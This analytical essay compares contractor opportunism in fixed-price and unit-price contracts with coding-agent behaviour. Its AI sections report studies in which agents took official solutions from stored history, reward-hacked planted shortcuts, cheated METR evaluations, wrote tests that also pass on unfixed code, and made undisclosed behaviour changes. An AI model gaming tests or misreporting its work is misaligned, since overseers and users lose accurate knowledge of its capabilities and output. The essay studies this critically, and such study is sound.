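Shading can be shown only on tasks that have an honest solution. Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, examined 3,810 passing runs in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026). On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, they confirmed violations on 73% of the compared tasks that Anthropic's Fable 5 had passed and 68% of those that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had passed. The most common method was finding the official solution in the project's stored history. The models' successors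 had much lower rates, 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Test conditions differed between models, which may explain some of the drop.

Fable 5 had violations on 36 of 49 tasks. Fable 5.1, a newer and closely related model, passed 24 of those 36, at least 20 of them without a confirmed violation. This suggests that Fable 5 often took the answer because that was easier than doing the work, though Fable 5.1 may just be better at programming. Fable 5.1 did not pass the other 12 tasks, so Fable 5's violations on those look more like the result of inability.

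*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, including test data that overlapped with the training data. A model trained on such data gets a high score without having learned much. Judges classified 57.1% of the submissions as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. Instructions do not always work as well as Ghosh's did. An instruction to produce valid results lowered the overall rate by only about six percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked more often when given it.

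### How capable is a model that cheats?

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what an agent can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. OpenAI reviewed and approved the post before publication, as a condition of sharing sensitive information.

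METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that counting the cheats as successes raised the estimate to over 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

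A hypothetical example shows why the scoring rule can matter so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person two days. It solves three honestly, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 60% if they count as successes and 43% if METR excludes them. Two-day tasks fall within the model's 50% horizon only if cheating counts as success. Excluding the cheating attempts also discards three of the ten results on long tasks, where evidence is scarcest.

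Counting a cheat as a failure is right unless Sol could have done the task honestly, in which case it is too harsh. The clinic would face the same uncertainty about a firm that had rigged its ninth check, since the firm might have been able to build the feature properly. The estimates do not show how often Sol cheated, because a few cheats on the longest tasks can change the horizon greatly.

### Tests that would have passed anyway

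Agents also write their own tests, which can be easy to pass without breaking any rule. Coding agents submit changes to public software projects as pull requests, which a human maintainer may merge. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 agent fixes for slow or wasteful software, using data up to October 2025. The researchers then reran 30 merged fixes that included changes to tests.

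In 17 of the 28 cases where a fix's own tests would run on the old code, they also passed on it. Making a program faster should leave its results unchanged, so an ordinary test of those results should pass both before and after the fix. A test of speed or memory, though, should fail on the old code. Nine of the 30 fixes included a performance check, but only two had tests that failed on the old code for a performance reason. One test allowed 100 milliseconds for a job that the old code finished in about 0.041 milliseconds, so it would fail only if the job became more than 2,000 times slower.

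Eighteen of the 30 fixes delivered the claimed improvement by Qi and colleagues' standard. Three improved the software by less than claimed, and nine made no significant difference or made it worse. Fourteen also made undisclosed changes to the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests did not cover. One of these, a change to a permission system, could block access that a user should have inherited. The sample favoured small, self-contained fixes that were easy to rerun, and gains from such fixes vanish easily, so the failure rate may be higher than for agent fixes generally.

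These weak tests do not seem to have made acceptance more likely. Maintainers accepted 55% of the fixes that changed tests and 58% of those that did not. Agents changed tests in 37% of their fixes, compared with 15% in an earlier study of human fixes in other projects, so there is no sign here that agents test less than people do. But if a maintainer never runs the tests on the old code, an agent has no reason to write a demanding one. Even that check is easy to satisfy. Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Cycle* that a test can fail on the faulty code and pass on the repaired code while covering little of what matters.

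### Passing by search alone

Some bad repairs pass their tests even though nobody meant to cut corners. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), reviews more than a decade of research on programs that repair other programs. Early systems generated many altered versions of the faulty code and kept one that passed the tests. Researchers call such a repair "plausible", and call it "correct" only if it does what the software is supposed to do. A repair overfits the tests used to find it if it passes them but fails in other situations.

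One study in the review found that plausible but wrong repairs outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. If a hundred wrong repairs pass the tests for every correct one, a random search that stops at the first pass will find a correct repair about 1% of the time. In another study, one setup let the program under repair help judge its own tests. Those early systems accepted bad repairs because they searched widely and their tests were too weak to reject most of them, not because they were trying to save effort or deceive anyone.

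The same selection can happen with modern agents. A reseller that runs an agent fifty times and delivers the first version to pass the clinic's twelve checks may deliver an overfitted version, even if every attempt was honest. Held-out tests reveal the overfitting but not its cause. Wu and colleagues also cite evidence of overfitting in repairs by novice human programmers, who may have taken a passing test to mean they were finished.

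### How close the match is

The evidence for an analogue is stronger here than for incomplete security repairs or swapped models, because the agents behaved differently when researchers changed what the agents knew about acceptance. Vaid's experiment meets the third condition most clearly, while the Scale AI comparison is better evidence that some agents take an easier route even when they could do the work honestly. No single experiment shows both in the same agents.

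Most of these agents, however, broke explicit instructions, so they were not shading quality in the strict sense. They were closer to a contractor who falsifies a test record than to one who applies a single coat of white paint. But such a contractor would be unlikely to admit it as readily as the agents did. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agent disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats he examined, although Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of theirs without being asked.

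The undemanding tests that Qi and colleagues found are closer to quality shading, since they broke no stated rule and probably took less work than good ones. It is unknown whether the agents would have written better tests for a stricter maintainer. A project could find out by telling half its agents that the maintainer will run their tests on the old code before merging anything, and comparing the two groups' tests. Rigged tests are the best-documented analogue so far, but they resemble breach of contract more than shading. The evidence on minimal testing is still too limited to show whether agents do it to save effort.

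## Narrow readings of the statement of work

The clinic's statement of work called for a "reminder" to clients, and the software firm sent emails rather than text messages because the word covered both. A supplier on a fixed price can treat every unclear requirement this way, picking the cheapest reading it could defend and counting anything the document leaves out as outside the job. It does not need to rig a test or hide anything, because the work matches the contract on one reading.

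### One requirement, 7 hours or 70

Suppose the statement of work also contains the sentence "The system shall export reports." The firm's programmer could finish this in a day or spend nearly two weeks on it.

| Question the sentence leaves open | Minimal reading | Hours | Generous reading | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which reports? | The list of appointments already on the screen | 2 | Appointments, missed visits and income per vet | 24 |
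| For what period? | Today | 0 | Any range of dates | 8 |
| In what format? | A plain text file that a spreadsheet can open | 3 | The same, plus pages laid out for printing | 16 |
| How does it arrive? | A download button | 1 | Also by email on the first of each month | 10 |
| How well tested? | The programmer opens one file | 1 | Every total checked against sample data | 12 |
| Total | | 7 | | 70 |

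If an hour costs the firm $60, the minimal reading saves it $3,780, or about 9% of the original $40,000 price. The manager could object that nobody pays for an export of a list they can already see. The firm could reply that she never mentioned income, printing or monthly emails, and that two days' lists are two reports. A fair reading is probably somewhere in between. The sentence also doesn't specify who may export, so a firm that treats anything unspecified as "out of scope" will let any member of staff download the clients' details.

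The firm has good reason to choose the minimal reading even if it may lose the argument. Suppose the minimal version takes 7 hours and the generous one 70. If the firm builds the minimal version and loses, it has to build the generous one after all, and 5 hours of rework bring its total to 75. On average, starting with the minimal version still takes fewer hours unless the chance of losing is above about 93%, leaving aside the quarrel itself and the damage to the firm's reputation. The firm also has a reason not to ask the manager what she meant, since she would probably choose the 70-hour version.

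### How one bank wrote its contracts

Buyers can respond by changing the contract. *Ex post adaptations and hybrid contracts in software development services* (Fink, Lichtenstein and Wyss, 2013) studied 270 software contracts that a large European bank signed between January 2000 and April 2003. The study sorted the contracts into five types and recorded how much business each vendor had already done with the bank.

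| Contract | Number | Average price | Vendor's earlier business with the bank | Share with local vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, no changes to the specification | 42 | $170,000 | $0.4 million | 33% |
| Fixed price, with a procedure for changes | 139 | $284,000 | $4.6 million | 86% |
| Part fixed price, part time-and-materials | 32 | $632,000 | $5.8 million | 94% |
| Time-and-materials with a price cap | 14 | $321,000 | $3.7 million | 93% |
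| Time-and-materials without a cap | 43 | $324,000 | $7.1 million | 86% |

Vendors whose fixed-price contracts ruled out changes had done about a tenth as much business with the bank as those on standard fixed-price terms. Vendors working under a price cap had done about half as much as those paid by the hour without one. Fink and colleagues interpret both caps as insurance against unfamiliar vendors. When they merged the capped and uncapped contracts into broader types, the link with familiarity weakened and mostly lost statistical significance. Familiarity therefore seems to have affected the bank's decision to add a cap more than its choice between fixed-price and hourly contracts.

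None of this shows a vendor behaving badly. Fink and colleagues assumed that a vendor with little past business or a foreign base was more likely to be opportunistic, and they could not ask the project managers why they had chosen each contract. The bank may have tried out newcomers on small jobs that were unlikely to need changes. The statistical analysis adjusts for price and duration, which only partly addresses this explanation. The count of past business also began in January 2000, so an old and trusted vendor would have looked new in the earliest contracts.

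A ban on changes would only partly protect the clinic. The firm could not charge extra for the missing reports, but it would still save 63 hours by not building them, and the manager would have no agreed way to ask for them. *Aligning flexibility with uncertainty in software development arrangements through a contractual typology* (Lichtenstein, Finkelstein and Wyss, 2018) analyses the same 270 contracts, ranks this type of contract as the least flexible, and warns that it raises the risk of costly renegotiation if the client's needs change. The bank's managers said they rarely left out the change procedure because doing so required the most complete design. A ban therefore works best when the specification already lists the reports.

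The bank could also add clauses that force the parties to compare their readings. *Contract Design Choices and the Balance of Ex-Ante and Ex-Post Transaction Costs* (Benaroch, Lichtenstein and Fink, 2016) counts the clauses in 210 software contracts with 54 vendors. About 76% had a warranty, 75% set a date for the customer's acceptance test, 67% had client-approved milestones, 57% required deliveries of unfinished parts, and 27% required regular meetings. Penalty clauses appeared in 63%, but they covered leaks of confidential data and poaching of the bank's staff, not poor software. An early delivery would help the clinic more than a warranty would, because the manager would see the plain text file while the firm could still build something else.

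The number of safeguards in a contract (warranty, acceptance test, penalties and protection of the source code) was practically uncorrelated with the vendor's familiarity (−0.004), which suggests that the bank did not write these clauses out of fear of unfamiliar vendors. Benaroch and colleagues had expected familiarity not to reduce the number of safeguards, because such clauses are fairly standard and parties that work together learn to write them. Familiar vendors had fewer milestones and meetings, which could reflect trust or less need to explain the bank's systems. Contracts for more complex systems had more safeguards and coordination, which fits the idea that complexity leaves more room to cut quality.

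The 210 contracts appear to come from the same bank in overlapping years, so the second study does not independently confirm the first. Benaroch and colleagues report a clause for handling changes in only 11% of contracts, whereas more than half of the 270 had an explicit procedure for them. The 11% figure may be an error, since its mean and standard deviation are identical to those for source-code protection. Neither study tracked what the vendors delivered.

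### Disputes, and the supplier's side

Kautz (2010), in *The Impact of Pricing and Opportunistic Behavior on Information Systems Development*, used data from the Danish IT industry to model how pricing, the division of risk and opportunistic behaviour together shape projects. He refined the model with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by withholding cooperation whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The model supports the idea that price affects behaviour after signing, but it does not measure how often suppliers read the statement of work narrowly. A practitioner article, RE Magazine's *Agility and Obligation*, calls fixed-price agreements "often conflict-laden" because nobody can define every requirement precisely in advance, and argues that they tempt contractors to deliver poor software.

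Courts sometimes reject the reading that is cheaper for the contractor. In *MT Højgaard v E.ON* (2017), the UK Supreme Court interpreted the specification for the foundations of an offshore wind farm. One part required the contractor to follow an international design standard, and another required a design that would ensure a lifetime of 20 years. The contractor followed the standard, which contained an error in a formula, and the foundations began to fail soon after completion. The court held that the contractor had to meet the stricter 20-year requirement as well as the standard, so the contractor had to bear the repair cost of about €26 million.

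The contractor had not been negligent, so the case is not an example of shading. It does show that a supplier can follow a detailed instruction in good faith and still break a broader promise elsewhere in the same document. The software firm's plain text file could likewise satisfy one sentence and still breach the contract if another says that the system must "support the clinic's monthly accounts".

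Buyers also have reasons to leave requirements vague. *The Fixed-Price Contract* argues that closing gaps in a specification costs both sides money, because they have to gather and exchange information. A fixed price forces the supplier to cooperate, but the customer prefers not to. The clinic's manager might need two days to write down which reports she wants. If she leaves it to the firm and it guesses generously, she gets $3,780 of work without paying for it. If it guesses too low, she can reject the result and demand more.

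The manager can also read the sentence too broadly. In the fourth month she might ask for a report on vaccinations, then one for the tax office, each time citing the word "reports". Because the price is fixed, the extra work costs her nothing. A firm that has dealt with such a client may start from the minimal reading because it expects to compromise. An outsider who saw only the plain text file could not tell whether the firm was exploiting the contract or defending itself.

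### Requirements that the tests leave out

A coding agent can also read its request narrowly, leaving out whatever the tests do not cover, such as the clinic's protection against double booking. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) examined fifteen systems' work on 500 real software repairs. For each repair, an AI agent read the original code and wrote a checklist of what a correct solution must do, giving the most important items the most weight. A second model then read each proposed change and marked every item as met or unmet.

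One of the repairs concerned Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django was including a table's default sort order when it grouped records, and the request was to stop this. One system removed the whole mechanism for adding sort fields to the grouping. This fixed the reported problem, but Django's grouping now also ignored any sort order a programmer had explicitly requested. The tests tried only the default order, so the change passed. It scored 0.083 out of 1 on the checklist, compared with 0.958 for the official solution.

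This looks like a narrow reading, since the change followed the request's literal wording but broke something that was implicit in it. Removing a mechanism may also have been easier than altering part of it. But the score exaggerates the fault. Gerek and colleagues found that most of the gap came from other checklist items, some of which required the official solution's method or marked working behaviour as broken.

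Such cases are hard to count. Of the 3,685 changes that passed their tests and received a score, 289 (7.8%) scored no higher than the average failing change. Of the 500 official solutions, 47 (9.4%) scored below 0.5, which is slightly lower than that average. Low scores were therefore no more common among the systems' passing work than among the official solutions, and errors in the checklists or the marking, rather than omissions, could account for all of them. In another Django task, four systems made the same change and nothing else, but three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24. Gerek and colleagues accept that their measurements do not show how often changes leave out requirements.

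Tests can also require more than the request did, much as a buyer can stretch the scope of a contract. In a third Django task, the request described a crash caused by entering an impossible year. Thirteen of the fifteen systems handled the error the same way as other bad input, and nine of those got a perfect checklist score. All fifteen failed because the test required the exact text "0-0-0", which was not in the request. An OpenAI audit cited by Gerek and colleagues found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 difficult tasks from the same collection. Treating every failed test as a sign that an agent read the request too narrowly would often mean blaming the agent for missing a requirement nobody had stated.

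### Doing more than the job needs

Agents sometimes do unnecessary work, so they do not always choose the reading that requires the least. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents using five models 200 reports of bugs that the official solution had already fixed. The right response was to leave the program alone, though agents could still edit tests and documentation. The agents changed the program anyway in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model.

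For two of the models, the study also varied the instructions and ran a second set of 150 tasks. In these tasks, a weaker model had tried and failed to repair the fault, and the right response was to finish the repair. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent left the program alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6, fault already fixed | GPT-5.4 mini, fault already fixed | Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed repair | GPT-5.4 mini, failed repair |
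|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Edit the code to fix it | 56.5% | 36.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Reproduce the fault first, then address it | 65.5% | 47.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Reproduce it, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5% | 88.5% | 81.3% | 93.6% |

Saving effort cannot explain the unnecessary edits, because editing takes more tokens than stopping. Some agents changed the code even after confirming that the bug was gone. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, since most training tasks require a change and so reward agents for making one. More reasoning made no significant difference. Among human suppliers, unnecessary work is more of a problem under hourly contracts than fixed-price ones.

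The results with failed repairs suggest the opposite. Given only the bug report, both models left broken code alone more often than they left working code alone. This comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but Gloaguen and colleagues also ran the failed-repair tasks with the failed repair removed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then solved 27.3% of them, compared with 8.7% when it started from the failed repair, and GPT-5.4 mini solved 24.4%, compared with 5.3%. The agents seem to have taken a half-finished repair as a sign that the job was done, much as a hurried reviewer might see a working download button and conclude that the system exports reports.

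When agents were told that leaving the code alone was acceptable, they made fewer unnecessary edits but neglected more repairs. The instruction seems to have made them more willing to stop, but not much better at judging when they should. A clinic that told its agent "do only what the statement of work requires" might likewise get fewer unwanted features, but more work that satisfies only a minimal reading of the statement.

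### Telling a convenient reading from a misunderstanding

A supplier that misunderstands requirements should sometimes choose the more expensive reading by mistake. Suppose a contract has ten unclear requirements, each with a cheap and an expensive reading that seem equally natural. A supplier choosing without regard to cost would pick the cheap reading nine or more times in only about 1% of such contracts. In practice, the two readings are rarely equally natural. The literal reading is often the cheapest, so a supplier may favor it without trying to save money. Requirements whose cheap reading is less natural therefore provide better evidence of whether the supplier is choosing readings to save money.

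Whether a supplier asks questions also helps to distinguish confusion from opportunism. A confused supplier gains from asking what "reports" means, while one that has found a convenient reading risks an answer that costs it $3,780. Silence is weaker evidence about an agent, which may be working with nobody available to answer. In the experiments with contradictory tests described earlier, two OpenAI models cheated far less once they could stop and flag the task for a human. But an impossible test is easier to flag than an ordinary sentence with two meanings, and an agent that sees only one meaning has no reason to ask.

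An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give agents the clinic's sentence about reports, with a simulated manager who answers questions truthfully, and vary only the number of tokens each agent may use. An agent that misunderstands the sentence should build the same thing whether its limit is high or low. If it builds the generous version when tokens are plentiful and the plain text file when they are scarce, the amount of work is influencing its choice. That could still be a sensible way to save tokens, provided the agent tells the manager what it left out. The most suspicious result would be an agent that asks about unclear sentences when every possible answer would take little work to carry out, stops asking when one answer would take a lot, and then reports the requirement as met.

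## Low bids recovered through change orders

The software firm that built the minimal version of "reports" saved $3,780, and if the clinic's manager later wants a report on income per vet, the firm can charge for it as a change order. A supplier that expects such requests can bid less than the work will cost and make up the loss on the changes.

Suppose the booking system costs the firm $42,000 to build, and a rival with the same costs bids $43,000. The firm notices that the statement of work does not mention deposits, and it knows from other clinics that vets usually want them. It bids $40,000 and wins. Halfway through the project the manager asks for deposits, which cost the firm $2,500 to build. Another company could build them for the same amount but would first have to spend $4,000 learning the unfinished code. The manager therefore can't save money by switching if the firm charges less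 than $6,500. The firm charges $6,000, which turns a loss of $2,000 into a profit of $1,500.

The firm loses $2,000 if the manager never asks, and it breaks even on average if the chance that she asks is about 57%. The bid also works only if she chooses by price and finds switching expensive. Many buyers do choose by price. *Get the Best Value in Transit Procurement*, a proposal from the think tank IFP, reports that roughly 80% of US highway construction contracts go to the cheapest bidder.

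In this example, the firm uses the gap in the contract to raise the price, and quality doesn't suffer because the clinic gets deposits that work. If the manager never asks for deposits, the firm has to find its $2,000 somewhere else and may shade quality to do it. A low bid doesn't prove that the firm planned to recover the money through change orders, since it may have underestimated the work (the winner's curse).

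### A skewed bid

Under a unit-price contract, a contractor can profit from changes without negotiating. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2007) gives an example from road building, simplified here to two items. The state's engineers estimate that a job needs 25,000 tons of asphalt and 10,000 square yards of sidewalk. One contractor reads the plans closely and expects the job to need 5,000 more tons of asphalt and 3,000 fewer square yards of sidewalk.

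| | Estimated quantity | Quantity he expects | Balanced price | Skewed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt (tons) | 25,000 | 30,000 | $25.00 | $26.60 |
| Sidewalk (square yards) | 10,000 | 7,000 | $9.00 | $5.00 |
| Total bid | | | $715,000 | $715,000 |
| Payment if he is right | | | $813,000 | $833,000 |

The two bids have the same total, but the skewed one ends up paying the contractor $20,000 more. He can give up part of that gain to underbid his rivals. If he lowers his asphalt price to $26.20, his total bid is $10,000 below the balanced one, and he still ends up with $8,000 more than the balanced bid would have paid him.

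He could go further and charge nothing for sidewalk and $28.60 for asphalt, which would raise his gain to $45,000. Bajari and colleagues report that prices of zero are very uncommon. Caltrans, California's transport department, can reject a bid that is badly out of balance. It may also renegotiate an item's price if the final quantity differs from the estimate by 25% or more, as it would for the sidewalk.

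The contractor might also misjudge the quantities. If the job turns out to need 5,000 fewer tons of asphalt and 3,000 more square yards of sidewalk, the skewed prices in the table cost him $20,000, and the extreme ones cost him $45,000. This risk seems to matter a good deal. Bolotnyy and Vasserman found that firms bidding on Massachusetts bridge maintenance, also under unit-price contracts, put lower prices on items whose quantities were more uncertain. This is consistent with contractors skewing their bids for profit but limiting the skew for fear of a large loss.

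Contractors also charge for bearing that risk. According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business (2023) summary of the study of 440 bridge projects, the state could pay 14.5% less in a typical auction if contractors faced less uncertainty. A buyer worried about skewed bids might therefore gain more from better quantity estimates than from stricter rules. *Bidding a la Hicks*, a working paper on the same kind of auction, challenges bans on skewed bids because firms can use their prices to protect themselves against a project's risks.

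### What contractors gain from changes to road contracts

If a contractor expects a dollar of profit from later changes, competition should lead him to bid a dollar less. Bajari and colleagues tested this on 1,938 bids for 414 unit-price paving contracts in California from 1999 and 2000. They had each firm's price for every item, the quantities the crews actually used, and the later payments for adjustments and extra work. They adjusted for the engineers' cost estimate and each firm's workload and distance from the site, among other things.

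Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis found that, for some kinds of change, bids were about two dollars higher for each extra dollar of later payments, the opposite of what the theory predicts. They argue that changes cost contractors more than they bring in, because crews have to stop and reorganise and the two sides spend time and money arguing. They call these adaptation costs. The published version, *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (2014), estimates them at 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid, much more than the profit contractors make from having few competitors or from knowing their own costs better than others do. If they are right, a typical California contractor would rather have a complete design than a chance to charge for changes.

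Bajari and colleagues inferred the adaptation costs from the bids rather than observing them directly, using a model that assumes contractors foresee the changes correctly. Difficult sites could also distort the estimates by producing both high bids and many changes. To reduce this problem, they compared projects supervised by different Caltrans engineers, who have some discretion over later payments, and still found large adaptation costs.

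They found little skewing. An item that overran its estimate by 10% had a unit price only about 0.25% higher. At that rate, the contractor in the example would have raised his asphalt price by less than 15 cents rather than $1.60. Overruns that nobody could foresee might hide some skewing, but an analysis based on information available before bidding gave nearly the same result.

Contractors in Vermont seem to have profited more. *Strategic Bidding and Contract Renegotiation* (Jung, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2016) covers all 312 construction projects that the state's transport agency auctioned between May 2004 and December 2009, again under unit-price contracts. About 82% had change orders. On those projects, the winning bid was on average 2.3% below the engineers' estimate and the final payment 5.6% above it.

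Much of the extra money in those averages paid for extra work or materials, and some compensated contractors for rising oil prices, so the apparent recovery of low bids was not all profit. To find out how much was profit, Jung and colleagues estimated the contractors' costs, which they could not see. They assumed that each firm chose its most profitable bid given its rivals' likely bids, and that firms know from experience which items tend to increase in quantity. For example, the quantity of one kind of asphalt pavement increased in 29% of the contracts that included it, while the quantity of partial structure removal did not increase in any of 71 contracts.

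They then compared similar road projects with two or three bidders. Profit margins were 3–4% higher on projects whose quantities grew, and 7–9% higher on the items that grew. Firms accepted lower margins on the other items, as expected if they were skewing their bids. Unlike the California study, this one detected no adaptation costs at the level of the whole project. The size of the effect is uncertain because an earlier version, in Jung's *Three Essays on Contract Renegotiation* (2014), put the difference on individual items at 16–18%, about twice the later figure.

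Another essay in the dissertation is more relevant to fixed-price contracts. It looks at extra work that was missing from the original list and had to be added by change order, much like the clinic's deposits. Jung found that contractors made about the same margin on these projects as on projects with no changes. He argues that bidders usually know equally little about extra work, so none of them can plan a low bid around it, and that the cost of adapting to it uses up the additional revenue. The software firm in the clinic example had an advantage over other bidders because it knew what other clinics had asked for.

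*Evaluation of Unbalanced Bidding on Highway Projects* (Shrestha and Paliwal, 2026) compared bids with engineers' estimates on 52 unit-price resurfacing contracts in Texas. Contractors charged high prices for some early items, such as traffic control, which would bring in money sooner. But they also charged high prices for later items, such as asphalt, and Shrestha and Paliwal found insufficient evidence of systematic skewing.

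### Turin chooses the lowest price

Italy comes closer to an experiment than these studies do, because its rule for choosing the winner changed. When it first let the lowest bidder win public works contracts in the 1990s, unreliable contractors systematically bid too low. The government eventually adopted a formula that automatically threw out the lowest bids and gave the contract to a bidder near the average. This encouraged firms to coordinate their bids, and after a case involving about 95 firms became public, the city of Turin went back to choosing the lowest bidder in January 2003. The surrounding county did the same two months later. The central government challenged the change in court, which stopped other authorities from copying it.

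Decarolis (2013), in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening*, compared outcomes in Turin with those over the same period in similar authorities that had to keep the formula. The contracts were mostly simple roadworks worth €300,000 to €5 million. Each firm bid a single percentage discount from a maximum price set by the authority, so it could not skew one item against another as it could with unit-price bids.

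| Effect of choosing the lowest price | City of Turin | County of Turin |
|---|---|---|
| Winning discount, as a share of the maximum price | up about 13 points | up about 8 points |
| Later cost overrun, as a share of the maximum price | up about 6 points | up about a third as much, not statistically significant |
| Delay, as a share of the agreed duration | up about 28 points | up about a third as much, not statistically significant |
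| Days between opening the bids and choosing the winner | up 24–34 | up 35–59 |

Decarolis says in his summary that renegotiation consumed at least half of the savings from lower winning prices, but his detailed estimates for the city range from a third to a half. On a contract with a maximum price of €1 million, the city would have signed for about €130,000 less, then paid back about €60,000 of that in renegotiation. It would still have saved about €70,000, but the road would have taken longer to finish.

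The county seems to have avoided most of the trouble by screening its bids. Its engineers could ask a bidder to justify a very low price and reject the bid if they did not believe the answer. In a later sample of Italian auctions, authorities rejected the lowest bid for this reason about 10% of the time. Screening also discourages firms from bidding very low, which may be why the county's discount rose less.

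On the same €1 million contract, the county would have saved €80,000 at signing and lost perhaps €20,000 of it later. The remaining €60,000 is about the same as the city's saving, given how uncertain these estimates are. Screening seems to have given the county a more reliable price and fewer delays without making the road cheaper overall.

The comparison between city and county covers only two authorities, and they differed in more than screening. The county depended more on money from the central government and had less freedom to pay for overruns, so its contractors may have asked for less because they expected to get less. Decarolis also measured screening only by the number of days before the award. He did not observe the quality of the work, so his figures would not reveal a contractor who both renegotiated the price and laid thinner asphalt.

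### When competition returns the money

A large overrun does not show that the buyer lost money. The clinic accepted a bid of $40,000 and ended up paying $46,000. The rival bid $43,000 and could also have charged $6,000 for deposits, which would have brought the clinic's total to $49,000. If both firms had expected the manager to ask for deposits, each could have bid as low as $38,500 and still covered its costs, because the clinic would then have paid $44,500 in total, which is what the system and the deposits cost to build.

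Before October 2016, a Czech authority whose project ran over budget usually had to hold a new competition for the additional work. A reform then let it amend the existing contract instead, as long as the net price did not rise by more than 30%. In *Easing Renegotiation Rules in Public Procurement*, De Jaegher, Šoltés and Titl (2023) compared construction, where overruns are common, with four other industries where they are rarer. About 40% of construction contracts awarded after the reform were later renegotiated, versus about 5% in the other industries. Their construction data do not separate unit-price from lump-sum contracts.

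Winning bids for construction fell by about 3% of the contract's estimated value, relative to the other industries, but final prices did not rise. A rough calculation gives a similar figure, since renegotiation raised the price by an average of 7.9% when it happened, and 40% of 7.9% is about 3%. Bidders seem to have lowered their bids by roughly the amount they expected to gain from renegotiation.

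The new rules also covered contracts already under way that had been awarded up to three years before the reform. Bidders on those contracts had not expected to be able to renegotiate, and final prices did rise. Change orders therefore cost the buyer more when bidders had not expected them, but not when all bidders could plan for them. This conclusion assumes that, without the reform, construction prices would have followed those in the other industries, as they had before it.

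Even then, the firm with higher costs may win. Suppose firm A can build the booking system for $42,000 and firm B for $43,000. Either can add deposits for $2,500, but B is better at haggling and would charge $6,500 for the change, while A would charge $4,000. A can bid as low as $40,500 without losing money and B as low as $39,000, so B wins with a bid just under $40,500, and the clinic pays about $47,000 in total. If both firms had to make changes at cost, A would win at just under $43,000 and the clinic would pay about $45,500. De Jaegher and colleagues found no convincing evidence that winning firms became less productive after the reform, but they did find signs that firms with a history of renegotiating won more often.

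Herweg and Schwarz (2017), in *Optimal Cost Overruns*, go further and argue that a buyer may do best by ordering less than it wants and paying for an upgrade later. Their argument assumes that suppliers' costs differ more for an elaborate design than for a simple one. Suppose two companies can build a bridge at the following invented costs.

| | Two lanes | Three lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | $10 million | $13 million |
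| Company B | $11 million | $16 million |

The third lane is worth $6 million to the buyer. If she asks for bids on three lanes, A only has to beat B's cost and wins at just under $16 million. If she asks for two lanes, both companies expect to sell her the third lane afterwards and split the gain equally with her. B would gain $0.5 million from the upgrade, so it can bid $10.5 million for the two-lane bridge. A wins at just under that price and sells her the third lane for $4.5 million. The recorded cost overrun is about 43%, but the buyer pays about $15 million in total, about $1 million less than if she had asked for three lanes at the start.

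Asking for the simpler bridge brought the two companies' costs closer together, which forced A to bid lower. The result holds only if bidders foresee the upgrade and renegotiation costs little. If delays and arguments cost the two sides more than $1 million, as the California estimates suggest they might on a project of this size, the buyer would have done better to order three lanes at the start. Herweg and Schwarz acknowledge having no direct evidence that buyers choose simple designs for this reason.

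### Change requests in software

The road studies are possible because governments publish the bids and record the final payments, often for each item. The studies of the European bank's software contracts do not show whether a vendor that bid low made up the difference later, so applying the road results to software means arguing by analogy.

Some differences make the practice more tempting in software. A replacement road contractor can see how far the last one got, while a replacement software firm has to read someone else's unfinished code before changing anything. A firm that has built booking systems for ten clinics also knows better than the eleventh clinic what that clinic will ask for. But a software client can postpone a feature more easily than a highway agency can leave a road unfinished. If the clinic's manager can do without deposits for a year, the firm may never recover its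 $2,000.

To tell whether a software firm planned this, one would need to know the costs it expected when it bid as well as its later charges. If a firm charges the clinic $6,000 for a change that costs the firm $2,500, it may be recovering a deliberately low bid, or it may have bid honestly and later found that it could charge more, and the clinic would pay the same total either way.

### Agents that bid, and firms that sell them

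A language model that writes the clinic's code neither bids for the job nor collects the fee, so it has no loss to recover. Its closest equivalent to a low bid is a low estimate. Suppose the manager asks three agents how many tokens the booking system will take and picks the one with the lowest estimate, two million. With the calendar half built, the agent asks for another million, and she agrees because starting again would cost more. This looks like the software firm's strategy, but the agent may simply have underestimated the work. If training rewarded agents for being chosen but not for being accurate, they could also learn to give low estimates without planning to ask for more later.

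In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models bargained with each other over supply contracts that could leave them better or worse off. Two perfectly rational parties would have agreed within two rounds whenever both could gain. More capable models realised more of the possible gain and more reliably avoided contracts that were worse for them than no deal. A weaker model might therefore sign a contract below cost by mistake, and a buyer could not tell from the price alone whether the supplier had made a mistake or planned to charge for changes. The experiment measured whether the agents agreed, how fast, and how much of the gain they realised, but not what they charged after signing.

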